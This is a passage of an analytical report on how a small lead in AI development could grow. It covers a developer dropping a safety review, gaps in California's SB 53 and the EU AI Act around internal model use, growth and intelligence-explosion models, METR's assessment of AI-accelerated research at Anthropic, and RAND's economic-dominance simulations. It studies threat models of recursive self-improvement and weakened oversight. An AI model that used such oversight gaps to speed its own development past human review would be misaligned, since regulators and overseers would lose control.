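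Some of the most useful advantages in a race do not appear in any measurement of a model. When A drops its human review, its next model arrives sooner but may have exactly the same compute, loss and benchmark scores as it would have had with the review. SB 53 would expose the change only if A had promised the review in its published framework. A would then have to follow the framework or publish a revised one with a justification. If the review was only an internal habit, A could drop it without telling anyone.

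A company can also gain speed by using a powerful model internally before selling it. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot reveal how much AI speeds up AI development, and that this requires evidence from inside the companies. The effect on outsiders' judgement can be large. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at released models could argue that Anthropic's rate of progress had stayed the same apart from one jump. Adding the unreleased models made the acceleration clear. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors.)

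SB 53 partly covers internal use. Large developers must address it in their frameworks and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks it creates. But the companies make these assessments themselves, and the duty covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In Europe, a developer may have to notify the Commission before release, because it has two weeks from when its model reaches the threshold or when it knows that the model will. Yet the AI Act excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a company puts a model on the market or into service, as well as models that exist solely for scientific research.

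Exemptions for research are hard to avoid, since developers need to study a model to make it safe, but they are also hard to police. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that would make future models more capable, but alignment, security and safety work are exempt. Tech Trenches objects that the company decides which work is exempt. Much research could count as either safety or capabilities work. For example, a tool that finds errors in training code may prevent a dangerous fault, but it will also speed up development of the next model.

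Even when a company gives outsiders access to its internal data, the public may not learn what made it faster. Anthropic let METR examine such data for its report on the pace of the company's progress, but removed much of the explanation from the published version. McCandlish said that the causes were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The concern about giving others a roadmap is serious, because publishing an efficiency gain helps every rival. But without the full explanation, readers cannot check how much of the speedup came from better methods and how much, if any, from less care.

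Several proposals would bring in outsiders earlier. UA.News reports that Amodei wants companies to assess risks before each new training run and before internal use, as well as before release. In November 2026, a California state report recommended independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and giving the state power to limit recursive self-improvement (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). The legislature has not adopted these recommendations. California passed two laws on AI auditors in September, but they do not require developers to be audited, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026).

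### A cheap filter and the price of a finer one

A compute threshold can be a useful first filter, even though it is a poor measure of danger. It spares nearly all developers paperwork, because few can spend millions of dollars on one training run. A developer knows early whether it will cross the threshold, and an inspector can check its claim against records of chips and electricity. Crossing the threshold leads to tests and reports, not a ban, so catching a harmless model does little damage.

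Missing a dangerous model is a much bigger failure, so Kaplan's disclosure is a strong reason not to rely on a threshold of 10²⁶ alone. Lawmakers could keep lowering the threshold, but to stay at the same level of capability, a threshold of 10²⁵ would have to fall to about 1.7 × 10²⁴ after one year and 2.8 × 10²³ after two. It would soon cover training runs that cost a few hundred thousand dollars. California's revenue condition would protect small companies from the heaviest duties, but it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model. The EU's power to designate a model by its capabilities is more flexible, but it depends on regulators finding out about the model in time.

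Lawmakers could instead apply the duties to every model that a large developer trains or uses internally. This would cover efficient small models and keep the number of regulated companies manageable. The burden would depend on how closely regulators examined each change.

Trying to catch every small gain would be very expensive. Suppose a company makes 500 changes to its methods in a year, and five of them weaken safety. Inspectors who catch 90% of the harmful changes and wrongly flag 10% of the harmless ones would flag about 54. Only four or five of those would be harmful, and the company would have to defend the roughly 50 others. Large developers could hire staff for this more easily than small ones, so the rule might protect the leader it was meant to restrain. The delays would also hold back efficiency gains that make AI cheaper without weakening safety.

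Regulators can prevent the cut that produced a 5% gain in speed without measuring the gain. They could require A to complete its review before using a new model, even internally, and send an inspector to check that the review took place. The inspector would still have to judge whether the review was thorough, particularly if A had replaced its human reviewers with an AI system, but that is easier than working out why A's latest model arrived two weeks early.

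## How a small lead grows under different kinds of growth

If no regulator stops developer A from dropping its review, the size of its lead depends on how much faster than B it improves and for how long. Let A(t) and B(t) be the two developers' capabilities after t years, and let R(t) be the ratio gap, A(t)/B(t). Their growth rates, g_A and g_B, are the change per year in the natural logarithm of capability. Then

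ln R(t) = ln R(0) + ∫₀ᵗ [g_A(s) − g_B(s)] ds.

The logarithm of the ratio gap is its starting value plus the sum of all later differences in growth rate. This follows from the definition of a growth rate, so it is true of any two developers and is not a prediction by itself. But it means that a developer can have a large lead only if it started far ahead or has grown faster than its rival by a wide margin or for a long time.

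### Steady growth

Suppose both developers train every model with the same amount of compute, and B's algorithmic efficiency rises sixfold a year, which is a growth rate of ln 6, or 1.79. A's growth rate is 5% higher, at 1.88, so the difference is 0.09 a year. If they start level, A is 1.6 times as efficient as B after five years, about 2.45 times as efficient after ten, and 100 times as efficient after about 51. Even after ten years, B is only six months behind, because its efficiency grows by a factor of 2.45 every six months.

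If B drops its own review after six months, A keeps a 4.6% lead in efficiency, or about nine days. That might win A a few customers, but it is too small to make A dominant.

A's lead grows faster if the whole industry speeds up. If both developers moved twice as fast and A kept its 5% advantage, A would be 2.45 times as efficient as B after five years instead of ten. That is still too slow for A to become dominant quickly. For a small lead to become a huge one within a few years, the difference in growth rates must grow too.

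### Growth that speeds up

The difference does grow under superexponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate rises over time. In 2025, Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought illustrated this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t),

where Y is an economy's output, Y₀ is its output at the start and k is a constant. The economy's growth rate at any moment is kY, so each time its output doubles, its growth rate doubles too. The equation can equally describe AI developers whose research speeds up in proportion to their capability.

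If k is 0.1, and A starts at 1.05 and B at 1.00, A at first grows at 10.5% a year and B at 10%.

| Years | A | B | Ratio gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 6.6 | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| 9 | 19 | 10 | 1.9 |
| 9.5 | 420 | 20 | 21 |

A's time lead is about 0.48 years in every row. B reaches A's current level 0.48 years later, so the ratio gap is the factor by which B will grow in that time. This factor rises from 1.05 at the start to 21 after 9.5 years because B's growth speeds up while the time lead stays the same. If A and B both grew at a steady 10% a year, the ratio gap would stay at 1.05, and if both added 0.1 a year, it would fall to about 1.03 after 9.5 years. A would be roughly half a year ahead in all three cases.

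How wide the gap becomes depends on how far A gets before growth slows. Combining the equations for A and B gives

R = 1 + (1/B₀ − 1/A₀) × A,

where A₀ and B₀ are the starting values. In the example, R is 1 + 0.048A, so A becomes twice as capable as B only when its own capability reaches 21, or 20 times its starting level. If B copies A, dominance is much further away. Suppose both start at 1.00, dropping the review raises A's k by 5%, and B drops its own review six months later. R is then 1 + 0.0025A, and A must grow 400-fold before it is twice as capable as B. Fast copying can therefore keep the gap small even during explosive growth, unless the growth continues for a very long way.

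The equation must fail at some point, because it divides by zero when t reaches 1/(kY₀), so output would become infinite after 9.52 years for A and 10 years for B. In reality, machines take time to build, materials and energy are limited, and eventually there are no better methods left to find.

Suppose growth follows the equation until capability reaches 100 and then stops. A reaches this ceiling after 9.42 years, when B is at 17, so A's capability peaks at 5.8 times B's. B catches up 0.48 years later. With a ceiling of 1,000, A's capability would peak at about 49 times B's, but B would still catch up 0.48 years after A hit the ceiling. A developer in A's position would have less than six months to turn its lead into a lasting advantage.

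### Could one economy outgrow the world?

Davidson used the equation to ask whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone. In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. When two countries grow at the same steady rate, the larger one stays larger by the same factor. AGI could change this if it automated physical as well as mental work. A country can't quickly turn extra income into more workers today, but it could then spend that income on more AI systems and robots, whose output would pay for still more of them. Larger economies would grow faster than smaller ones, and the leader might eventually produce more than 99% of the world's output.

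Suppose a leading country starts with 60% of world output, the rest of the world behaves as a single economy, and both follow Davidson's equation. The leader's economy must grow about 196-fold to reach 99% of world output, while the rest of the world's only triples. Davidson expects output would eventually have to double every couple of years for a country to pull away like this, and thinks doubling within weeks may be possible near the limits of technology. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

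This basic argument leaves out trade and the spread of technology, and Davidson is unsure of the conclusion because he considers the spread of technology a serious objection. The leader's dominance might also be temporary, since its growth would stop at the limits of technology and the others would catch up. But while it was ahead, the leader could claim resources that nobody owns yet, such as the Sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth. If a country with 90% of world output took 90% of the solar system's resources, it could keep that share after its technological lead had gone.

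A single company would find this harder. Davidson imagines one that first gains a monopoly on the most advanced AI and then has to acquire more physical capital than everyone else before its rivals catch up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. A company that started with $1 trillion would need to double it every month for nine months, which would give it $512 trillion. Davidson had estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double soon after AGI, and at that pace the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months. Davidson originally thought the company would probably fail, but later thought its chances were better because AI might become far more capable than AGI before the nine months began.

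### Feedback in AI research

An economy needs factories and robots to grow this way, but AI software could improve using the chips developers already have. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) considers what would happen if AI systems could do all the work of AI research. These systems would find more efficient algorithms, which would let the same chips run more or better AI researchers. Those researchers would then find further improvements. If this feedback keeps accelerating progress, the result is a software intelligence explosion.

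Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Many models represent the balance between these two effects with a number,

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs.

In a simple version, AI does all the research, the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to efficiency, and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. If r is 1, every doubling takes six months, so five doublings take 30 months. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the one before, and five take 24 months. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer than the one before, and five take 44 months.

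The value of r also determines whether a lead grows or shrinks in relative terms. Suppose A and B follow the same path, with A a fixed time ahead. If r is above 1, growth speeds up and the ratio of A to B rises. If r is below 1, growth slows down and the ratio falls, even though A stays just as far ahead in time.

Eth and Davidson conclude from past rates of progress that feedback could overcome the diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, build a fuller model that includes how far software is from its limits and how much less each extra researcher adds when many work in parallel. They acknowledge that both papers draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues, so the second paper is not independent support for the first.

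Those past rates may also be misleading, because some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. Mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model processes each token, might make a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ operations 4 times as efficient. If developers invent a method like this and then train much larger models, part of the measured gain comes from the larger scale. Developers would not get that part of the gain during a software intelligence explosion, because compute would barely grow.

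The size of the error depends on how companies measure efficiency. In another invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. It calculates that the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company should train a smaller model with the 2026 algorithms and 10²⁵ operations. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match this smaller model, the true gain is 2.5-fold.

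Davidson expects the real error to be small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months and compute does not grow much in that time. But even a modest error matters if r is close to 1. In the example, the correction lowers the growth rate of efficiency, and therefore r, by about a quarter. An estimate of 1.2 would fall to 0.9, which implies a slowdown instead of an explosion. Davidson wants companies to publish how their new algorithms perform at the old scale, so that outsiders can make this correction.

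AI could also help design better chips and produce more of them. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes these two feedback loops from the software loop. They would probably widen the gap between A and B less than the software loop would, because chipmakers sell to several developers, while A can keep a better algorithm to itself, at least for a while.

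### Evidence that progress has sped up

AI progress has sped up, but this alone does not prove that AI caused the change. Epoch AI reports that its capabilities index has grown faster since April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI can complete, accelerated by 40% in October 2024. A new training method, such as the one behind reasoning models, could raise the rate of progress once, whereas feedback would keep raising it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compares patterns including a straight line, a line with one bend and curves that keep getting steeper. These patterns can look very similar over a few years, but they imply very different futures for a small lead.

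The most direct evidence of feedback comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its employees between 12 August and 29 October 2026. The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, on which the company made as much progress between October 2025 and October 2026 as it would have made in about two years at the old rate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports how the estimate changes with the method.

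| Measure | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |
| Anthropic's models on the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| All developers' models on the index | 1.4 times |

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, though with great uncertainty. On the simplest reading, Anthropic now moves twice as fast as before, and would move 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

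The result surprised close observers. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to thezvi. Anthropic had been more cautious in public than in private. In August it said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the main indicators in the private version of the same document. In that version, however, Anthropic described its central estimate as more likely too high than too low.

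The doubling is uncertain. The index mostly covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement in other work. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. On the other hand, METR may have underestimated the acceleration if some rates of progress have risen again very recently. Readers can't weigh these possibilities because Anthropic removed so much from the published report.

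Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those who used the company's best internal model estimated in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. A few months earlier, they had given half that figure for Claude Mythos 5. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount. If AI made 55% of a company's work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the company would move only twice as fast.

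The assessment is strong evidence that AI now speeds up AI research at one company, but weaker evidence of an explosion. Anthropic might have gained a better research tool and settled at a faster pace. Runaway feedback would require each improvement in the models to raise the pace enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next one, and a single year of faster progress cannot establish that. METR still sees a significant risk of further acceleration, because it found no strong diminishing returns and no bottleneck likely to prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in the finding about bottlenecks, because its understanding of them changed several times during the assessment.

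### Possible bottlenecks

Research includes much more than writing code, so when coding gets faster, the other work may limit progress. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) applied several standard economic models to this figure and estimated under all of them that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

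The argument depends on how far extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every project needs fixed amounts of code and other work, even instant coding could only double the number of projects and the amount of useful code. Researchers who produce eight times as much code must therefore be using more of it per project, perhaps to test more ideas. In a common economic model that allows this kind of substitution and gives coding and other work equal weight, eight times the code means about 2.8 times the research. But the extra code may be worth less. One commenter on Kwa's note could test more product ideas than before, but found good ones only about as often as before.

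Experiments are another likely bottleneck, because they need chips as well as researchers. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments and AI makes the rest ten times as fast, the project finishes only 1.8 times as fast. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically reduced the computing power experiments need, so the waiting time could also shrink. AI researchers might also learn more from small experiments. But small experiments can miss the value of scale-dependent algorithms, which weakens that reply. In Davidson's hypothetical mixture-of-experts example, a small test would show a gain of 10%, so a researcher might discard a method that would have made a large run four times as efficient.

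Training a new model from scratch takes months, which limits how quickly one generation of AI can build the next. Efficiency gains can partly ease this limit too. A developer whose algorithms become four times as efficient could halve the length of its next training run and still get a model that would have needed twice the compute with the old methods. That model would be less capable than one from a full-length run, which would have been equivalent to using four times the compute. Developers can also improve an existing model with further training instead of starting again.

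AI may also lack the judgement to decide which research is worth doing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026, presents METR's latest tests of public models. METR's staff judged none of the new AI evaluations the models designed to be useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by trial and reward when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is much harder to reward a good choice of research direction, because its value may not be clear for a long time.

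Poor judgement is a strong objection to the claim that AI can already do research alone, but a weaker objection to feedback, because people can choose the direction while AI does the rest. Anthropic seems to work this way now. Its employees told METR that AI mainly assists them, and Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, quoted by ETV Bharat, said METR's view was that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. The pace doubled despite these limits. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it fully. By November, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, according to its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

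Full automation would remove the human part of the work, and it may happen soon. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data to project that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining tasks will be automated as quickly as the earlier ones were. METR's tests give some reason to doubt this, since the remaining tasks are likely to be the ones that need judgement.

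### A faster company or a faster industry

AI-assisted research gives A a longer time lead only if it helps A more than B. METR found an acceleration of 1.4 times across all developers' models, compared with 1.9 times for Anthropic's models alone. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other developers. The difference therefore does not establish that Anthropic is pulling away.

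If the difference were real, it would matter far more than skipping a review. If A now makes two years of progress at the old rate in each calendar year and B makes 1.4, then after a year B needs another five months to reach A's level. Dropping the review gained A only about 17 days in its first year. The two advantages could also combine. If the review had delayed A's researchers in using each new model, dropping it would let them start on the next one with better tools.

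If B's research speeds up as much as A's, A's lead in time stays the same. The ratio between them would still widen, because each day of delay would represent more progress. Other developers are trying to achieve the same feedback. OpenAI has reported strong progress towards building an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express.

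## When feedback turns a head start into economic dominance

Faster research is only one way a lead can grow. A developer with a better model also wins more customers, learns from how they use it, and can spend their money on more chips. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, published by RAND in February 2026, the economist Tobias Sytsma asks whether such gains could make a lead permanent even if the leader's methods keep spreading to its rivals. He models two competing economies after AGI arrives. Each is a country or a group of allied countries, so companies A and B might both be in the leading economy.

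A leader has a decisive economic advantage when feedback widens its lead so far that the follower can no longer respond. This differs from a first-mover advantage, which is temporary. It is also weaker than Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, because a very rich country cannot necessarily force others to obey it.

### Three gaps that affect each other

The model follows a technology gap x (how much better the leader's technology is), a deployment gap z (how much more labour its economy gets by using AI) and a hardware gap h (how much more computing capacity it has). Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio. A gap of 0 means the two economies are level, and a gap of 0.69 means the leader has twice as much. The gaps change over time as follows:

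dx/dt = φ + λx·x + β·min(z, h)

dz/dt = ξ + ρ·x + λz·z − τ·max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = ψ + μ·y + λh·h

Here y is the income gap, and μ has nothing to do with the μ in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

| Coefficient | What it measures | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
| λx | How fast a technology gap shrinks (negative) or enlarges itself (positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
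| λz | How fast a deployment gap shrinks | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast a hardware gap shrinks | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much the leader's technology gains from running more AI | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology speeds up deployment | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much extra income adds to hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ | How strongly a shortage of hardware holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |

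If λx is −0.14 and nothing else affects the technology gap, the gap halves in about five years. The term min(z, h) means the leader learns only from AI it actually runs. If it wants to deploy more than its hardware can support, it learns nothing from the extra demand, and the τ term pulls deployment back towards what the hardware allows.

The income gap depends on how quickly investors respond. If they respond at once and hardware is plentiful, y = x + z, so an economy with twice the technology has twice the income. If they respond slowly, that economy's income is only about 1.6 times as high at first, because capital accounts for 30% of output and takes years to build up.

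### When the gaps widen

Once the head start is over, φ, ξ and ψ are zero. Suppose hardware is plentiful and λx is negative, so the technology gap tends to close. Each year, deployment adds βz to this gap and the spread of the leader's methods removes −λx·x. The two balance when x = βz/(−λx). With this value of x, the deployment equation becomes

dz/dt = (βρ/(−λx) + λz)·z.

The deployment gap grows if the bracket is positive, which means that

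βρ > λxλz.

The left side is the strength of the deployment flywheel, the loop in which the leader learns from using AI and improves its technology, which leads to more use. The right side measures how fast the gaps would close without this loop. It is positive because λx and λz are both negative.

In Sytsma's flywheel case, λx and λz are both −0.2, and β and ρ are both 0.9. Each gap would halve in about three and a half years on its own, but the gaps widen because βρ (0.81) is greater than λxλz (0.04).

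When deployment outgrows hardware, the leader can learn only from what its chips can run. With fast investment, the income gap is then x + h, and the technology gap settles at x = βh/(−λx). The hardware equation becomes

dh/dt = (βμ/(−λx) + λh + μ)·h,

so the gaps widen if

βμ > λx(λh + μ).

In the hardware-reinvestment loop, the leader spends its extra income on chips, runs more AI on them, learns from doing so, and earns still more. A hardware shortage slows the leader, but it can also protect the leader from a follower that is too poor to build as much.

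In a case that Sytsma calls the stable gap, λx and λh are −0.15, β is 0.2 and μ is 0.05. The left side is 0.010 and the right side is 0.015, so the gaps close. Only the shortage of chips keeps the follower in contention. With plentiful hardware the gaps would have widened, because ρ is 0.4 and λz is −0.15, which makes βρ 0.08 and λxλz only 0.0225.

The flywheel case diverges even with scarce hardware, since μ is 0.1 and λh is −0.2, and 0.09 is greater than 0.02. But the shortage slows the divergence, so that the gaps eventually double about every four and a half years, compared with every year when hardware is plentiful. Because the gaps are logarithms, each doubling squares the ratio, so a leader with twice the follower's income would later have four times as much and then 16 times.

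If λx is positive, a technology gap widens on its own. Both inequalities then hold throughout the ranges in the table, provided β, ρ and μ are above zero, because the right side of each inequality is zero or negative. λx could be positive if AI sped up the leader's own research, as in a software intelligence explosion, by more than the spread of the leader's methods helped the follower.

### Why the size of the head start matters less

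The inequalities do not include φ, ξ or ψ. The head start determines how large the gaps are at first, and the other coefficients determine whether they grow. Doubling the head start in all three areas doubles every later gap, but it can't turn a shrinking gap into a growing one.

The size of the head start can change the date of dominance by more than a decade. If the income gap, measured on a log scale, doubles every four and a half years, as it eventually does in the flywheel case with scarce hardware, a leader that starts with 5% more income than the follower has 100 times as much after about 30 years. A leader that starts with 50% more reaches that ratio in about 16 years.

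Even a gap that closes may close too slowly to help anyone. In the stable-gap case, the gaps eventually halve only every 32 years. A leader with twice the follower's income would still have nearly 1.6 times as much 20 years later. Near the boundary between widening and closing, a follower might not notice for a generation whether the gap was growing or shrinking.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these coefficients, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn uniformly at random from the ranges in the table. The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then faded. Without counting the gaps' effects on each other, a middling value of 0.5 would give the leader an advantage in each area of about 13% after 3 months and 2.7-fold after 24. The longer head starts were therefore much larger than anything developer A could gain by dropping a review.

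The table shows how many runs had coefficients that make the gaps close, and how many reached a hundredfold income gap within 20 years.

| Head start | Gaps close, fast investment | Gaps close, slow investment | Hundredfold gap, fast investment | Hundredfold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 24% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% | 22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% | 20% | 57% | 46% |
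| 24 months | 22% | 20% | 62% | 58% |

The gaps close in about 20% of runs regardless of the length of the head start, as the inequalities imply. A longer head start only makes the diverging runs more extreme.

If the two economies started out equal, the leader's would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower's every year to become 100 times larger in 20 years. By then, a leader spending a tenth of its income on hardware would be spending ten times the follower's entire income. Lowering the threshold from 100 to 50 would raise the share of runs that cross it by only about one percentage point.

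In the other diverging runs, the leader's income after 20 years was on average only 1.3 times the follower's. Sytsma counts these runs as decisive economic advantages because the gap is still growing, but a follower in that position has hardly lost its ability to compete.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) had technology that enlarges its own lead (a positive λx). The hardware-reinvestment loop accounted for 80 of the rest and the deployment flywheel for 2. The flywheel rarely produces a gap that large by itself because deployment soon outgrows the hardware, and the leader then has to buy more chips to keep going. In Sytsma's shorter account of the work, the median time to a hundredfold gap is about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it. The fastest runs took about three years.

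### Why these shares are not probabilities

The range for λx largely determined how often the simulated economies diverged. A positive λx always makes the gaps widen, and because the range runs from −0.30 to 0.50, λx was positive in 62.5% of draws on average. A range from −0.50 to 0.30 would have reduced that share to 37.5%.

Runs with a positive λx were much more likely to reach a hundredfold gap. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of those, or 78%, reached that gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, roughly four in ten diverged, but only 82, about 5%, reached a hundredfold gap. If someone accepted all of Sytsma's other ranges but thought there was a 10% chance that technology would be self-reinforcing in this sense, they would put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 13%. If they thought there was a 50% chance, they would put it at about 42%.

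The top of the range for λx comes from a rough calculation with Eth and Davidson's estimates. AI software has recently doubled in efficiency about every six months, a growth rate of 1.4 a year. Sytsma supposes that automated research would make progress four times as fast, that half of this progress would matter to the wider economy, and that a quarter of the resulting advantage would stay with the leader:

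0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53,

which Sytsma rounds down to 0.5. The half and the quarter are assumptions made for simplicity. There is also a mismatch in the calculation. It gives the amount by which the technology gap would grow in a year, whereas λx is a number that the model multiplies by the gap. The two agree only when the gap is 1, meaning that the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good as the follower's. For smaller gaps, the model understates what the leader would gain from automated research, and for larger gaps it overstates it.

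The calculation also assumes that only the leader automates its research, but its rivals are trying to do so too. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a post on the blog thezvi, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's prospectus as saying that its core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. Friar (2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer, reports in *The Work Now Within Reach* that the company's researchers use 3.1 days of AI agent work for every day of human work. If all competitors automate at about the same pace, λx could stay negative while AI progress accelerates everywhere.

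Sytsma says the results describe how the model behaves and are not forecasts. Sytsma also calls the findings robust, which is true in a limited sense. When Sytsma changed key coefficients in the example cases by 20%, almost every case kept the same kind of outcome. Such small changes do not test whether the range for λx is reasonable.

### What a follower can do once it is behind

Sytsma took the runs that reached a hundredfold gap and let the follower intervene with one of two policies when the leader's income was five times the follower's. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's supply of advanced chips and slows its research and construction. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries. The table shows how many runs then stayed below a hundredfold gap until year 20.

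| Policy | Strength | With self-reinforcing technology | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denial works well against the hardware-reinvestment loop because it weakens several links at once. At medium strength, it cuts β and μ by 20% and makes a hardware shortage 40% more restrictive. In the runs where denial fails to prevent the hundredfold gap, it still delays the gap by nearly five years. However, the percentages for runs without self-reinforcing technology come from only about 80 runs.

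The policies do poorly against self-reinforcing technology partly because their effects are small. Even strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06, so a λx of 0.25 would fall to 0.19 and the technology gap would still reinforce itself. A policy that lowered λx by 0.3 might work far better, but it is hard to see how a follower could achieve that.

Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully, and the simulations with self-reinforcing technology support this. In those simulations, strong denial succeeded in about 25% of runs when the follower acted early, and in less than half as many when it waited for a fivefold gap. Without self-reinforcing technology, force appears to matter more than timing. Strong denial worked about equally well over a range of early starting points, while moving from weak to strong denial at a fivefold gap tripled the success rate.

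The follower in these simulations can also slow the leader's research and limit its chip supply at no cost to itself, even though it has only a fifth of the leader's income. A real follower could do this only if it controlled something the leader needed. At present, the leader mostly restricts the follower, with the United States limiting China's access to advanced chips.

### How far the two loops already operate

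OpenAI describes its business in almost the same terms as the model. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, Friar (2026) writes that more computing power leads to better models, which attract more users, whose payments finance more computing power. From 2023 to 2025, OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.2 to about 1.9 gigawatts (the power its chips and data centres draw), and its annualised revenue grew from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (August 2026), Friar adds that OpenAI also learns from how people use its products, and calls the result a "compounding advantage".

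The figures are consistent with a hardware-reinvestment loop, but they don't establish one. A company that expects more customers will also buy more chips, so customers and chips would grow together even if the extra chips did nothing to improve its models. Fast growth also doesn't necessarily mean a growing lead, because OpenAI is not the only company whose business is compounding. Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion to about $17 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026.

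Anthropic's accounts are better evidence that hardware can limit deployment. In the third quarter, customer demand exceeded what its chips could supply, and it bought $5 billion of short-term computing capacity at much higher prices than usual, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. This purchase and a $2 billion charge for matching donations helped turn a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. Revenue growth also slowed, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

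Hardware spending already exceeds the bottom of Sytsma's range for μ, which corresponds to about 0.3% of total output a year. According to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to invest $720–740 billion in 2026. That is about 0.7% of world output. The top of the range, 10%, would require something like a wartime mobilisation.

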